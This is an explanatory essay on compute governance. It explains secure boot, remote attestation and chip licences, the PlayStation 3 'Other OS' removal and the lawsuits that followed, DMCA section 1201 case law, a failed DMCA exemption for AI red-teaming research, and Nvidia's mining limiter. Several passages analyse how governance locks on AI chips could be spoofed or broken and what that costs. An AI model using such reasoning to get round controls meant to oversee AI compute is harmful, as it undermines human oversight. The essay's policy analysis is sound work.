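# Using hardware and platform controls to restrict who can build or run AI systems

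## How a computer can be made to refuse its owner

A hardware or platform control is a technical mechanism that lets someone other than a computer's owner decide what the computer may do. This is usually the manufacturer, a software company or a network operator, sometimes acting on a government's orders. Games consoles that start only approved games and phones that install apps from a single store both work this way. Since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, governments and researchers have looked at using such controls to decide who can build or run artificial intelligence.

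*Compute* is the computing power that an AI system uses, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). *Training* is the long calculation that sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. *Inference* is the much shorter calculation a trained model does to produce an answer. An *AI chip* is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, sold mainly for training and inference in data centres. *Compute governance* is policy that regulates AI by regulating access to compute.

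### The layers of control

Suppose a translation firm wants to adapt an existing language model to legal contracts and then use it every day. This takes a little training followed by a lot of inference. The job can pass through six layers, and at each one another party could stop it.

| Layer | What can stop the job | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Circuits and secret numbers fixed at manufacture | The chip's designer, such as Nvidia |
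| Firmware and driver | The chip starts only firmware with a valid signature; the driver can slow or block some kinds of work | The chip's designer; on Windows, Microsoft signs drivers too |
| Operating system or app store | The system loads only approved software | The device maker and the system's publisher, such as Microsoft, Apple or Google |
| Cloud provider | The provider closes the account or disconnects the machine | The company that runs the data centre |
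| Network | The operator drops traffic to certain addresses | Internet providers, often under a government order |
| Model provider | The provider turns down the customer, the country or the request | The developer that keeps the weights |

In chips, firmware and operating systems, control depends on a key, which is a number that somebody keeps secret. Data centres, networks and model providers exercise control through a list of accounts, any of which they can switch off.

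The firm does not have to deal with all six. If it buys its own graphics card and downloads a model whose weights are public, no cloud company, network operator or model provider has any control over it after the download finishes. If it uses a chatbot in a browser instead, the model provider decides almost everything. Even large developers can depend on other companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

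*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever physically has a chip can keep everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A cloud provider can therefore refuse a customer without cryptography, but a manufacturer that has sold a chip and shipped it abroad needs cryptography because the buyer now has the chip.

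### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

The basic tool is the digital signature, a number attached to a file. Only the holder of a private key can compute the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, approves three methods. The oldest, RSA, is simple enough to do by hand with tiny numbers.

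1. The signer picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. These two are the public key. The signer keeps the number 7 private. (Seven works because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 × 10, the two primes each less one.)
2. A hash function boils the file down to a short number, the digest. Say it is 4.
3. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
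4. Anyone who receives the file computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the signature is good.

If someone alters the file, its digest changes to, say, 5, and the old signature no longer matches. Making a new signature requires the private key, 7. Anyone can factor 33 into its two primes and use them to work out the 7, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers that large on today's computers.

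Secure boot applies this check at start-up. The manufacturer writes the public key, 33 and 3, into memory that cannot be changed. When the device is turned on, code in that memory checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the operating system in the same way. If the owner edits the bootloader, its digest no longer matches the signature, and the device stops. The check works even if the owner can read the public key, provided they cannot replace it and the manufacturer keeps the private key, 7, secret.

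Nvidia's H100 chip starts up in much the same way. Nvidia publishes little about the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by intercepting communications between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents. According to them, a small processor inside the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the controlling firmware before running it. An H100's owner can run their own programs on it, but only on top of firmware that Nvidia has signed.

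On a Windows PC, several parties share control over what software may start. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy with a Platform Key at the top, which typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer. The enrolment keys below it may include one of Microsoft's and others from manufacturers. Any holder of an enrolment key can change the lists of what may and may not start. Microsoft introduced the system with Windows 8 to keep out malware that loads before the operating system. On most PCs the owner can turn it off, so it works mostly in the owner's favour, but without that option the same mechanism lets the key holders block software the owner wants to start.

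The keys also have to be replaced from time to time. The Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 expire between 24 June and 19 October 2026. Microsoft says that a PC that misses the replacements will still start but will get no new protections for the early part of start-up. PCs were designed to keep working in this case, whereas a chip with an operating licence, a signed permission with a time limit, is designed to slow down or stop when the licence runs out.

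Attestation lets a remote party check what a machine is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general scheme in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the body that standardises the internet's protocols. The following example again uses made-up numbers.

1. A server sends the chip a random number that it will use only once, a *nonce*. Say 8.
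2. The chip takes the digest of the software it has loaded, 4, and combines it with the nonce. A real chip would hash the two together; here simple addition gives 12.
3. The chip signs 12 with a private key of its own. Let that key be 27, with 55 and 3 as the public half. Dividing 12²⁷ by 55 leaves 23, and the chip sends 23 back.
4. The server computes 23³ = 12,167, divides by 55 and gets 12, which is what approved software and a nonce of 8 should give.

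*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three things a server must verify from such a reply: that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the software's digest matches a trusted reference, and that the nonce is fresh. The signature can be traced because the manufacturer signs each chip's public key, vouching that the matching private key exists only inside that chip. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. If the server's next nonce is 9, the correct reply is 13, and the server rejects yesterday's 23.

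The secret key behind attestation is harder to protect than the one behind secure boot, because it sits in the customer's hardware, while the manufacturer can keep the secure boot key. An owner who could read the attestation key could write a program that gives the approved answer while the machine runs something else. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases a device's own user or owner must be unable to extract its keys. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the H100's silicon during manufacture, and that only one internal processor can read it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires the AI chips in machines that hold valuable weights to prove their identity and firmware with hardware-protected keys, in a way that does not depend on trusting the host computer. The customer may have years to try to extract the key. How long it stays secret depends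 on the chip's *tamper resistance*, meaning how hard it is for the holder to alter the device or read its secrets without destroying it or leaving traces.

Attestation also stops nothing by itself, but it can give someone else a reason to refuse the owner. In examples from Birkholz and colleagues, a bank declines to deal with an unverified machine, and a manufacturer withholds an AI model from the customer who bought the device. An owner who needs nothing from anyone else can ignore a failed check. A passed check shows only that the chip is genuine and runs the expected software. An H100 smuggled across a border would still pass the check unless the scheme also ties the chip to an owner or a place.

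### Why regulators look to compute

A regulator could target data, algorithms, researchers or machines. Sastry and colleagues made what is now the standard case for targeting the machines, and they credit T. Hwang with an earlier outline in 2018. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a handful of firms control its production.

Computing power is detectable because large AI clusters are hard to hide. Their example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a serious power connection. Computing power is excludable because a chip running one person's calculation is not available for another's, whereas people can copy a published dataset or algorithm around the world almost for free. (One of their illustrations is RSA, the arithmetic above, which the US government tried and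 failed to restrict access to in the 1970s.) It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the design market for data-centre graphics chips.

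Each of these properties is weaker than it first appears. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not show what runs inside it. Monitoring only the best-known AI developers is also not enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

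Counting chips measures computing capacity, but legal rules often depend on how that capacity is used. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report. Ansari also warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing is temporary. According to one estimate in the review, on-chip metering of computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

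Excludability is the most important property, and it belongs to whoever has the chip. The seller has the chip before a sale, so an export ban can work. A cloud provider keeps the chips in a data centre it rents out, so requiring it to check its customers can work. After an outright sale, the buyer has the chip. A government that wants to keep some control over sold chips has to put its own key, or the manufacturer's, inside them and rely on tamper resistance to keep it there.

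### Building a model and running one

The case for controlling compute is mostly about training, which uses enormous amounts of it. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's count as of July 2026, and training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A good graphics card, doing roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 160,000 years to match Grok 4's run. Data centres have grown to meet this demand. The largest one in December 2025 could have completed more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

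Running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). For a model with 32 billion weights, a thousand-token answer therefore takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, which is under a second of arithmetic for the same card. The real wait is longer because the card has to fetch the weights from memory for every token. Epoch AI found, with data up to August 2025, that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models of about this size that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. It adds that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. For open-weight models of any size, many of them far too large for a gaming card, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag behind the best closed models at four months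 since January 2026.

Running one copy of a model takes little compute, but serving many users takes a lot. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Over that year, roughly half of its compute went to research and training and the rest to serving about a billion users. A limit on chips would severely constrain a service of that size but would hardly affect one person running a downloaded copy.

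Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating training because individual copies of a model are too easy to run and too hard to find, so a regulator who waits for deployment has waited too long. A sceptic can conclude from the same fact that controlling training only delays access by a few months, after which anyone with a decent computer can run a comparable model. The four-month lag does not settle the disagreement, because developers first had to train each leading open model on a large cluster, and a control that also covered those clusters would presumably lengthen the lag. The figures do show that controlling who builds a model does not automatically control who runs it, and that once weights are public, many people already have the chips to use them at home.

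### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow range from a games console to proposed treaties, and the same four questions apply to each.

1. **Whom was the control meant to exclude?** A lock that defeats a hobbyist may not trouble a government. Ansari separates commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states for this reason, and argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, since making it impossible is too much to ask.
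2. **What enforced it?** It may have been a key in silicon, a clause in a contract, a customs officer or a criminal statute, and often a weak lock had a strong law behind it.
3. **How well did it hold?** What matters is how long it lasted, and also what a single failure cost. One leaked set of weights can serve everybody, while one smuggled chip is still one chip.
4. **Who else bore the cost?** Controls fall on every buyer of a device, including people nobody had in mind, and there is a long-standing argument that a general-purpose computer cannot be closed to some uses without being closed to its owner in general.

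## Breaking digital locks: the PlayStation 3 and the law against circumvention

In November 2006 Sony began selling the PlayStation 3, a games console that could also work as an ordinary computer. A menu option called "Install Other OS" let owners install Linux, a free operating system, alongside Sony's own. Sony's system ran only software that Sony had signed, but owners could use Linux to run any program they wrote. A layer of Sony's software underneath Linux blocked its access to the graphics chip and the parts of the machine that protected games. In April 2010 Sony removed the option from consoles people had already bought.

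Researchers wanted the console for its processor, the Cell, which combined one ordinary core with several small ones built for fast arithmetic. The console was also cheap. By most estimates, Sony sold the early models for less than they cost to make and planned to earn the money back on games.

### A supercomputer made of consoles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory opened its Condor Cluster in Rome, New York, on 1 December 2010. Littell (2010), in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*, lists 1,760 PlayStation 3 processors and 168 graphics processors, though Graham (2010), in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read correct input*, another Air Force article, counts 1,716 consoles. The cluster could do 500 trillion operations a second. It cost about $2 million, according to Popular Science's *Air Force Unveils Fastest Defense Supercomputer, Made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s* (2010),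 which the laboratory put at 5 to 10 per cent of the price of an equivalent computer built from scratch. It also used about a tenth of the power. It was roughly the 33rd largest supercomputer in the world, according to *US Air Force connects 1,760 PlayStation 3's to build supercomputer* (2010). The Air Force planned to use it for radar, satellite images, pattern recognition and research on artificial intelligence.

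Five good graphics cards now match the cluster, which would need more than 600 years to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But in 2010 a public body could assemble serious computing power from consumer goods, as long as the manufacturer let buyers run their own software on them.

Sony began removing Linux support from the PlayStation 3 in September 2009, when it released a slimmer model without the option. US Air Force engineers dealt directly with Sony to get the older "fat" models, according to GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s*. On 1 April 2010 Sony removed the option from the fat models as well through a firmware update, citing security. George Hotz, an American programmer, had announced that January that he had got past part of the console's protection, and Sony was presumably worried about copied games.

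Owners could refuse the update, but a console without it could no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, or play new games and films that required the newer firmware. Most owners wanted those things more than Linux, so Sony could enforce the change on machines it no longer owned. The Air Force needed nothing from the PlayStation Network, and its consoles kept Linux. But the laboratory told the news site Ars Technica in May 2010 that refurbished consoles came back from Sony with the new firmware, so it would have trouble replacing any that failed.

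### Two lawsuits

Buyers started suing in April 2010, arguing that Sony had advertised a feature and then taken it away. Their class action took eight years. A district judge dismissed it in 2011, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived part of it in 2014, Courthouse News recounts. In 2016 Sony agreed to pay $55 to people who could prove that they bought a fat PS3 and used Linux on it, according to Truth in Advertising's *PlayStation 3*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the deal in January 2017. She found the claims process too burdensome and the lawyers' request for $2.25 million out of proportion to what buyers would get, Courthouse News reported.

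On 8 June 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a new settlement in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). Sony would pay $65 for each valid claim from a fund that Courthouse News put at $3.75 million, enough to pay about 58,000 claims in full before lawyers' fees. Court filings cited by Courthouse News put US sales at ten million consoles, priced from $400 to $600, so the settlement cost Sony less than 40 cents per console.

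The other lawsuit began after Hotz published material in January 2011, nine months after the update, that let PS3 owners run software without Sony's approval. Sony sued him in federal court in San Francisco, accusing him of violating section 1201 of the US copyright statute by circumventing the console's locks and by distributing tools for doing so. It also alleged copyright infringement, breach of the PlayStation user agreement, and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The hacking claim was odd because the computer Hotz was accused of accessing without permission was his own PS3.

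A judge temporarily ordered Hotz to stop distributing the material. The two sides settled that spring, so no court decided whether a PS3 owner may break the lock on their own console. Hotz accepted a permanent injunction but admitted no wrongdoing. The injunction applied only to him, and by then his material had spread across the internet.

Members of fail0verflow, a group that had also worked on the console, argued in December 2010 that Sony had provoked the hacking. They said skilled hackers had mostly left the PS3 alone while it ran Linux and started on it after Sony removed that feature. The timing only partly supports them, since Hotz announced his first success before the update.

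### What section 1201 forbids

Congress added section 1201 in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), to give copyright owners more protection in what the U.S. Copyright Office calls the emerging digital environment. It addresses breaking digital locks rather than copying, the main subject of ordinary copyright law. A law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), warns that a person can violate section 1201 without infringing any copyright, though courts disagree on this.

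Section 1201 contains three bans. If an e-book opens only with a password, someone who breaks that lock violates the ban on circumvention, and someone who sells a program for breaking it violates the ban on supplying access tools. The second ban covers any product that is mainly designed for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. If the book opens freely but a lock stops the reader from copying pages, selling a program that defeats the lock violates the third ban, which covers tools for getting round copy protection. Section 1201 does not forbid using that program, because ordinary copyright law already covers unlawful copying.

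The statute protects a lock only if it "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. A lock meets this definition if, in its normal operation, it requires some information, process or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, for access to the work. Despite the word "effectively", the lock can be quite weak.

A plaintiff can claim either actual losses or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool. Courts can triple the award against someone who offends again within three years. Circumvention is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000, and later offences carry up to ten years and $1 million.

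Congress also wrote some permanent exceptions into the section, including ones for law enforcement, encryption research, security testing and reverse engineering to make programs work together. Other uses need a temporary exemption. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes petitions for these exemptions and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption lasts three years and covers only the act of circumvention. A farmer may therefore be allowed to break the lock on her tractor to repair it, but the exemption doesn't allow anyone to sell her a tool for doing so.

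### Does a violation need a copyright infringement?

US appeals courts disagree about whether someone violates section 1201 by breaking a digital lock and then making legal use of the work behind it.

In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage-door openers sued a company that sold universal remote controls. Chamberlain's opener contained a copyrighted program meant to accept only Chamberlain's remotes, and Skylink's remotes bypassed this restriction. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink. Homeowners had bought the opener and were entitled to run its program, so opening the door did not infringe the copyright. The court held that the law against circumvention applies only when the forbidden access is reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects. Otherwise, it reasoned, any manufacturer could add a small program and a lock to a product and use copyright law to control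 what buyers did with it.

The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result for a different reason in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers would not work with toner cartridges that lacked an approved chip, and Static Control sold chips that passed the check. Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the program running its printers. The court disagreed because the check stopped people from using the printer, but anyone who owned one could still read the program directly from its memory.

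The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded Warden, the software that Blizzard, the game's publisher, used to detect such programs. The court found that players who used the program broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. MDY had still violated the ban on supplying access tools, because the wording of that ban covers access to a protected work and does not require infringement. The court accepted part of the reasoning in *Lexmark*. Because players could read the game's code on their own disks at any time, Warden did not control access to the code. But it did control access to the live game world, which players could reach only through Blizzard's servers.

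The wording of the statute supports the Ninth Circuit's reading. So does the exemption procedure, since Congress would hardly need a way to exempt non-infringing uses every three years if those uses were already legal. The Federal Circuit's worry about manufacturers is also well founded, as its own case and Lexmark's show. The Supreme Court has not taken up the disagreement.

### An AI chip with a lock

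Suppose an AI chip's firmware checks for a signed licence every month and stops the chip from calculating if it finds none (a later section covers real proposals of this kind). A company buys a thousand of these chips, removes the check and trains its own model.

Section 1201 applies only if the lock protects a copyrighted work. The training run cannot be that work, because copyright does not cover methods or calculations. The company's own model is a weak candidate, because the company would probably own any copyright in it and could give itself permission. That leaves the manufacturer's firmware and drivers, which copyright covers as computer programs.

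Whether the lock controls access to the firmware depends on the design. If anyone with the chip can read the firmware from its memory, and the licence is needed only to make the chip calculate, the lock is like the one on Lexmark's printer. But if the manufacturer encrypts the firmware and the licence supplies the key, nobody can read or run the program without a licence, so the lock controls access in the ordinary sense.

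| Reasoning applied | Readable firmware; the licence only switches calculation on | Encrypted firmware; the licence supplies the key |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexmark* | Owner probably not liable | The "open front door" argument no longer helps the owner |
| *Chamberlain* | Owner probably not liable | Owner probably not liable if they only run the firmware that came with the chip |
| *MDY* | Owner probably not liable, unless a court treats the running firmware like a live game world | Owner probably liable |

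These are predictions, since no court has ruled on such a chip. They suggest that a manufacturer could turn a weak claim into a fairly strong one just by encrypting its firmware. The *MDY* row matters most in practice, because Nvidia and AMD are both headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

An owner who edits the firmware also separately risks infringing copyright, because editing it means making an altered copy of someone else's program. US law lets the owner of a copy adapt it when this is an essential step in using the program with a machine. But software companies often license programs without selling copies, and someone who only holds a license does not have this right. Even *Chamberlain* might not protect the chip's owner then, because removing the restriction would involve actual infringement.

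The temporary exemptions do not help much either. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes exemptions for unlocking televisions, voice assistants and routers, which are all consumer devices or close to it. According to Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*, the Office extended its repair exemptions in 2024 to equipment for preparing food in shops and restaurants but declined to extend them to industrial devices in general. Data-centre chips seem much closer to industrial devices than to food equipment.

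A law written for compute would have to forbid removing the limit on a chip's calculations, whether or not that limit protected a copyrighted program. It would also have to make the lock compulsory, because section 1201 protects the locks that companies choose to install but does not oblige them to install any. The law would have to change who can permit circumvention as well. At present a copyright owner can authorise anyone to circumvent its own lock, so a chipmaker could lawfully unlock chips for a favoured customer. A public agency would need the power to enforce the law, because a chipmaker that has already been paid may have little wish to sue a good customer.

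The penalties would need rethinking too. Suppose a company unlocks 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. If a court counts each chip as one act of circumvention, statutory damages come to at most $25 million, while the chips cost $300 million. Criminal liability depends on a motive of commercial or private gain, which a cloud company would have but a military laboratory would not. US copyright law also generally doesn't apply abroad, where the buyers who most concern US officials are. Proposals for tracking chips have been based on export law and computer-misuse law instead.

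European law is similar but more closely tied to copyright. Article 6 of the 2001 EU Copyright Directive requires member states to ban both circumvention and the supply of tools for it, but protects only measures that prevent acts the copyright owner has not authorised. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice added that the protection must be proportionate and told national courts to consider whether a console's lock also blocks lawful uses. Ordinary computer programs, including most firmware, fall under a separate software directive, which restricts the trade in tools whose only purpose is circumvention but does not ban circumvention by a device's owner. A European company that removed the licence check from its chips would probably face less legal risk than a Californian one, though the seller of the tool might not.

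### Asking permission to study AI

The one attempt so far to use the exemption procedure for AI safety and bias research failed in 2024. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study built-in biases and share the findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). An existing exemption covered good-faith security research, but a biased answer is not obviously a security flaw. During the proceeding, the proposal widened to "trustworthiness" research, which included sexually explicit and copyright-infringing outputs, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports.

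Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the subject was important but recommended refusing the exemption. She found that the harms researchers described came from companies' control over their own online platforms, not from section 1201. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". She also thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises on these exemptions, made a different recommendation.

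Perlmutter's reasoning on this point is hard to fault. A researcher might send a chatbot thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and lose her account for it. She may have violated the provider's terms of use, but she has not broken a lock on a copyrighted work. An exemption would not restore her account, because the model runs on someone else's computer and the owner can refuse her access for any reason or none.

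The refusal even helped researchers a little, because the Copyright Office confirmed that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, therefore counts the reasoning as good news. (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) The clarification does not change contract law or anti-hacking law.

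The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and on 28 October 2026 it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing all but one of them, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). New proposals and the contested renewal go through three rounds of comments, due on 7 December 2026, 22 February 2027 and 22 March 2027. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, counts 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions, which the Office has sorted, together with the contested renewal, into ten classes. One proposal would let owners of smart televisions remove software that recognises what they are watching.

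One of the planned renewals would continue to let researchers at non-profit institutions break digital locks on books and films for text and data mining. Publishers had raised the question of AI training. According to Gayed, the Office replied that the exemption permits compiling training data sets for AI models, within its existing limits on who may use it and how.

The contested renewal, which covers the repair of medical devices, is the closest parallel on the list to the AI chip. A hospital buys a scanner, but the manufacturer sells access to the servicing software separately. Independent repairers want to break the lock on that software. *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* (Weld, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an industry challenge to the exemption, holding that such repairs count as fair use. Eight weeks later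 the Office decided that new evidence from manufacturers and their allies justified a full review. According to Gayed, the servicing company Trimedx told the Office that locks had forced it to choose between paying the manufacturer's inflated prices and leaving a machine out of use. Anyone who bought an AI chip with an expiring licence would depend on the chip's maker in much the same way, and any exemption they obtained would come up for renewal every three years.

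The officials who decide may also change. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would move powers from the Library of Congress to the Register. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that the bill's sponsors presented a fundamental change as a technical one.

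### Doctorow's argument about general-purpose computers

The legal disputes rest on the assumption that a lock on computation can work. The writer Cory Doctorow challenged it in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Berlin in December 2011. He argued that nobody knows how to make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. Given enough time and memory, any such computer can carry out any calculation that another can. A legislator can order carmakers to leave out hands-free phones and the result is still a car, but there is no equivalent way to leave one program out of a general-purpose computer.

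According to Doctorow, the closest thing to a computer that cannot run certain programs is a complete computer with added software that monitors what the owner runs and blocks some of it. This works only if the owner cannot remove the software, and preferably cannot find it. So people who want the restriction also come to want laws against explaining how to remove the software. Film and music companies were the first to ask for such laws, and Doctorow expected many other industries to follow with better reasons.

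A model with a single weight shows why forbidden training is so hard to distinguish from other programs. Suppose the weight is 2 and the input is 3. During inference, the model multiplies them and answers 6. If the right answer is 9, training has to correct the weight. The error is 6 − 9 = −3. Multiplying it by the input gives −9, and subtracting a tenth of that from the weight gives 2.9. The model's next answer is 8.7, which is closer to 9. Training used only multiplication and subtraction, which weather forecasts and video games also use. A chip can check for patterns typical of training, but a programmer who knows those patterns can rearrange the calculations to avoid them.

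This seems right about perfect filters, but a regulator who cares about the largest training runs may only need to make them much more expensive. Whether an imperfect lock does this depends on how much it costs to break a second time.

Suppose that unlocking a $30,000 chip requires physical work that takes a technician a day, costs $2,000 in labour and parts, and ruins one chip in twenty. Unlocking a cluster of 20,000 chips would then cost $40 million, plus $30 million for the thousand ruined chips. It would also keep 80 technicians busy for a year, and a workshop of that size is hard to hide. Now suppose instead that the lock has a software flaw that costs $5 million to find, after which unlocking each chip costs almost nothing. That is $250 a chip for the large cluster, but nobody with a single chip would pay $5 million to unlock it. So a lock with a software flaw burdens small users more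 than big ones, at least until somebody publishes the method, as Hotz did for the PlayStation 3.

Even the physical version may not be enough, because it adds only $70 million, or about 12 per cent, to the cost of a $600 million cluster. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so 12 per cent is less than a month's growth. A government that badly wanted the cluster would pay. To deter such a buyer, breaking the lock would have to cost many times the chip's price or leave the chip much slower.

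A commercial company is easier to deter. It needs new chips, firmware updates and technical support, and it has assets that a court can reach. The Air Force is a fair example of how large institutions behave. When it needed consoles that could run Linux, it went to Sony for the old models instead of trying to break the new ones. So an imperfect lock backed by law could plausibly restrain most lawful businesses while doing little against a determined state, and Doctorow's argument does not rule that out.

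His point about owners still applies when the aim is only to raise costs, because the lock still needs software that the owner cannot remove. Confining it to data-centre chips would spare most people and leave them free to run downloaded models at home. But the companies and universities that owned locked chips would have to trust code they could not inspect, and a ban on circumvention can make it risky for outsiders to inspect it for them. NTIA (2024) reports that after two decades of these proceedings it has seen many access controls used for purposes unrelated to copyright, including by software vendors resisting research that could uncover flaws in their products. Such a flaw in a chip might let an attacker steal a model's weights or shut down a data centre, and the people best placed to find it would need legal advice before looking.

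## Graphics cards sold with some uses cut back

Nvidia has sold chips that run any program but do one kind of work badly, a narrower restriction than the PlayStation 3's lock on which programs could start. In 2021 it used software to halve the speed at which its gaming cards could mine a cryptocurrency. From late 2022 it made versions of its AI chips for China with slower links between chips. Since about the end of 2017, its licence terms have also barred the use of gaming cards in data centres, even if they would work well there.

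### The mining limiter

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by repeating a fixed calculation, called a hash, billions of times. Gaming cards were very good at this, and miners rated them by how many million hashes they could compute per second (MH/s). TechPowerUp published an estimate that miners and scalpers (who bought cards to resell at a profit) got about 700,000 gaming cards, roughly a quarter of the current-model cards, in three months during the boom of early 2021.

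Nvidia announced its response that February in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The driver for the RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by around half. Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers. It also had a separate line of cards to sell to miners, called CMP, which had no display outputs. The best of these was slower than an ordinary RTX 3080 and used more power, at 86 MH/s on 320 watts compared with 98 MH/s on 224 watts, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. In one quarter that summer, Nvidia sold $266 million of CMP cards, against the $400 million it had expected, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

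An owner can get around a limit in a driver by installing a different driver, so Nvidia relied on signature checks like those in secure boot. Its head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, claimed that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*.

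Within three weeks, Nvidia itself undid the limiter by releasing a test driver that left part of it out. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the card would still accept those copies because the driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date.

| Date | Share of full Ethereum speed that miners could get |
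|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | About 50% on the new RTX 3060 |
| Mid-March 2021 | Up to 100% on the RTX 3060 in some set-ups, through Nvidia's own mistake |
| May 2021 | About 50% again, on a revised RTX 3060 and new batches of three other models |
| August 2021 | About 70% |
| Early May 2022 | 100% on most limited cards |
| A few weeks later | About 90% on the last two models |
| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |

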